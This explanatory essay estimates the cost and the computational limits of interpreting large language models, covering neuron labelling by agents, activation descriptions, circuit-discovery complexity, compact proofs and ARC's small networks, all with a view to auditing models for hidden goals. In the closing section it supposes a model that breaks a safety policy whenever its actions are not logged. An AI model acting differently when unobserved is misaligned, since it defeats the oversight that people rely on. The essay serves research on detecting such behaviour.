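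### Labels and pairs

Developers don't publish the sizes of their strongest models, but the design of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model is public. It has 80 layers with 28,672 MLP neurons each, or 2,293,760 in total. That is five times as many as in the Llama model whose neurons Choi and colleagues labelled. At their human expert's pace, one person would need nearly 140 years of full-time work to label them all.

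Haklay and colleagues' agent made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. At that rate, it would need about 33 million calls to study every neuron. This is an extrapolation, because the agent studied attention heads and whole MLP blocks rather than individual neurons, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. It also explained each component's role in only one task, for which the component was already known to matter.

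The language model's cost depends on how much text the agent reads and writes, not on how many tools it calls. The agent grouped its calls into an average of 4.5 rounds per component, or about 10.3 million rounds for the whole network. Assuming 10,000 tokens per round and a price of $5 per million tokens, each round costs 5 cents and the whole job costs about $516,000. Doubling either assumption doubles the total.

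Other assumptions change the total much more. If $n$ is the number of neurons, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} = \frac{2{,}293{,}760 \times 2{,}293{,}759}{2} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{12}$$

| What the inspector explains | Rounds | Cost at 5 cents a round |
|---|---|---|
| Every neuron, one round each | 2.3 million | 115,000 dollars |
| Every neuron, 4.5 rounds each | 10.3 million | 516,000 dollars |
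| Every neuron's role in 100 tasks, 4.5 rounds each | 1 billion | 52 million dollars |
| One pair of neurons in 100,000, one round each | 26 million | 1.3 million dollars |
| Every pair of neurons, one round each | 2.6 trillion | 132 billion dollars |

A single round may be enough for a neuron, since Haklay and colleagues' one-shot system did about as well as their agent. A company that trains models of this size could easily afford the work in the first two rows. It could perhaps afford the third, but a model that answers questions on any subject performs far more than 100 tasks.

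Explaining the interactions is feasible only if the inspector can first discard nearly all the pairs. Edge attribution patching could do this quickly, but its estimates apply to particular inputs, so it could discard a pair that matters only on rare inputs. Going beyond pairs would take far more work, since there are about $2 \times 10^{18}$ groups of three.

The cost also depends on which components the inspector labels. If each layer had a sparse autoencoder as large as the one Paulo and colleagues used, with 131,000 features, the inspector would have about 10.5 million features to label and about 21 times as many pairs to explain as with neurons. A frontier model could also be larger than this Llama model. If it had ten times as many neurons, labelling them would cost ten times as much and explaining every pair a hundred times as much.

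Using more machines would shorten this work but not make it cheaper. If a round takes a minute, one agent would need about 20 years to study every neuron, while a thousand copies would need about a week. Studying every pair of neurons would take a thousand copies about 5,000 years. Cheaper computing would lower the cost, but the number of pairs would still grow with the square of the number of neurons.

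### Reading activations in bulk

The compute needed to train an NLA is easier to estimate, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured it for Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 processors each, or 576 processor-hours. It raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. These figures cover one layer and exclude the warm start.

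If the compute needed grows in proportion to the size of the target model, training an NLA for each of the 80 layers in the larger Llama model would take about 120,000 processor-hours, or about $360,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Better descriptions would cost disproportionately more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explained variance rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of steps by about the same factor.

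Running the NLA on many transcripts could cost more than training it. An NLA produces about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing a 10,000-token transcript at one layer takes 5 million tokens, which costs $25 at $5 per million. Describing it at all 80 layers takes 400 million tokens and costs $2,000. For a thousand transcripts of 100,000 tokens each, describing a single layer would take 50 billion tokens and cost $250,000, and another model would then have to read the descriptions.

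Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript much longer than 10,000 tokens, although long transcripts are common in their audits. They also rule out running an NLA on every token a model produces during a full training run. SAEs and probes might require little enough computation for that. Sampling 50 tokens from a 10,000-token transcript, as they did to measure awareness of being tested, reduces the computation by a factor of 200 but leaves 99.5 per cent of the tokens unread.

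### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) examined how hard it is to find the neurons in a multi-layer perceptron that together produce a behaviour. They call a group of neurons a sufficient circuit if it still gives the whole network's output when the other neurons are switched off. The whole network is always a sufficient circuit, so the useful question is whether a small one exists.

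An inspector could test every group of neurons, but $n$ neurons form $2^n$ groups. Fifty neurons form about $10^{15}$ groups, and doubling the number of machines would let the inspector include only one more neuron in the same time.

A cleverer search may not help much. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a circuit below a given size is NP-complete, even for a single input. An inspector can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it, but no known method always finds one in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Finding a circuit that works on every input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out failure on every input. The difficulty remains in shallow networks. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee even a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

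These limits apply to any computer, so an AI inspector is no better able to get around them than a person with the same software. But they are worst-case results, and training might produce networks that are easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often find conflicting circuits or circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour.

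An inspector can also settle for what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which may be larger than the smallest one. It is sufficient to produce the network's output for a given input, and it contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. To find one, she switches off the network's neurons one at a time until the output changes. The last neuron she switched off and the ones still on form the circuit. This works whenever the output has changed by the time all the neurons are off, and it takes at most one run per neuron.

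But many of the other neurons in the circuit may be unnecessary, and the circuit may fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think that a popular automatic method, which removes one component at a time, succeeds mainly at finding such circuits. An inspector who used one to infer a goal would have good evidence about the inputs she tested and much weaker evidence about the rest.

### Proving what a network does on every input

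A mathematical proof could cover every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues wrote proofs about 151 very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Each transformer had one attention head and no MLPs, and was trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There were only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could run them all and compare the accuracy that shorter proofs guaranteed with the true accuracy.

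They first worked out how the models solve the task. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and it copies whatever it attends to. They used this to avoid checking every input. For example, they proved that if a model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that combine them. They got still shorter proofs by replacing parts of the network with simple approximations and assuming the worst about whatever the approximations left out.

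| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also approximate parts of the network | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement based on how the parts vary | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Approximate more of the calculation | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

The first shortcut made the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. The next made it 16 times shorter again and lowered the guarantee by 25 points. The models were almost always right, so these losses came from gaps in the explanation. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be stronger when the approximation matched the model's attention more closely.

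The savings in computation would be larger on longer inputs. Adding a fifth number would multiply the computation needed to run every input by about 80, but the computation needed for the three-number proof by only about 1.6.

The main obstacle was proving that small errors wouldn't accumulate. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's matrices separately, each approximation was good, and the combined error was small in practice. But they couldn't explain why the errors didn't build up, so they had to assume in the proof that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude too large, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. The network had only one layer, and Gross and colleagues expect the problem to continue across the layers of larger networks.

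They suspect there is often no short explanation, in terms people could understand, of why such errors stay small. Running the same proof on more machines would produce the same weak guarantee sooner, but an inspector that doesn't need human concepts might be able to use a longer or stranger explanation.

A proof also requires a formal statement of the claim. "The output is the largest number" is easy to state formally, but a developer who wanted to prove that her model had no hidden aim would first have to define "hidden aim" precisely enough for a computer to check.

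### Networks with a few hundred weights

ARC, which funded Gross and colleagues' project, works on estimates as an alternative to proofs. An estimate doesn't have to allow for the worst case in whatever it leaves out. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* introduced a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC's researchers had spent longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

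ARC considers an explanation of a network good if it lets someone work out the network's accuracy from its weights. ARC usually aims for an estimate at least as accurate as one from running the network on random inputs for the same computing time. A stricter test, called surprise accounting, adds up, in bits, the coincidences that the explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. ARC considers the network fully understood only if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it.

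One network with 10 parameters passes both tests. It receives two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and its preference between the two possible answers is

$$\Delta = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and take different values in six regions of the input space. In four regions, the values guarantee the right answer. In the other two, they are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network can go wrong only when $x_0$ and $x_1$ are very close. ARC calculated from this that the network should make about one error in 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the measured rate.

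The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights accounts for 14 bits, comparing $a_0$ with $a_1$ in the first four regions accounts for 4, and their near equality in the other two accounts for 22. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation. The same approach would fail on a deep network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and a list of them would soon contain more information than the weights.

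The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has also put substantial effort into understanding a 432-parameter network that picks the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. The researchers worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons compute. One holds the largest number seen before the most recent one, and another computes how much the most recent number raises that maximum. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and the researchers' approximations became less accurate as they moved on to more complicated neurons.

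The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it would be a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as running it on random inputs does. ARC has since beaten random testing on much wider networks, but those networks were untrained.

The Llama model has about 160 million times as many parameters as the 432-parameter network. Multiplying the cost of understanding the small network by that number wouldn't give a meaningful estimate, because there is no finished method to scale up. Extra machines could help only by speeding up the research needed to find one.

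ARC's standard is much stricter than an inspector needs for many purposes. Someone who understood only those five neurons could tell that the network keeps track of the largest numbers it has seen. In a language model, though, an unexpected aim could be in the part that nobody has explained.

### Searching for one suspected goal

A search for one suspected goal costs far less. Suppose an inspector thinks that a model breaks a safety policy when nobody is logging its actions. She writes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether logging is on, and uses gradients to pick the 1,000 neurons that seem to affect the decision most. At the same rate as before, an agent would need 14,200 calls to study these neurons, which would cost about 225 dollars at the assumed price. Running one round on each of the 499,500 possible pairs of these neurons would cost another 25,000 dollars, about one five-millionth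 of the cost of doing the same for every pair in the network.

A short list of suspect neurons also makes some of the hard problems manageable. Adolfi and colleagues show that an inspector can check whether a behaviour survives the removal of any combination of neurons from a chosen set, and that the time this takes grows steeply only with the size of the set. Twenty neurons form about a million combinations, which a computer can test one by one.

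If a researcher searches for a particular goal and finds it, she has evidence for that goal, but the model may have others. If she doesn't find it, she has evidence against that goal only, and only for the inputs and neurons she chose. For example, prompts that differ in what they say about logging wouldn't reveal an aim that depends on who the user is. And someone auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before it began replying in Russian probably wouldn't have thought to test whether the user's language mattered.

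With more machines, an inspector can test more suspected goals, and copies of an AI system can easily divide this work. But ruling out every goal on her list doesn't show that the model has no others, because she can't be sure the list is complete. This matters less to an AI system deciding whether to give a model a single task, since it can limit the list to goals that would affect that task. A developer releasing a model to the public can't do this, because she doesn't know what people will use the model for.
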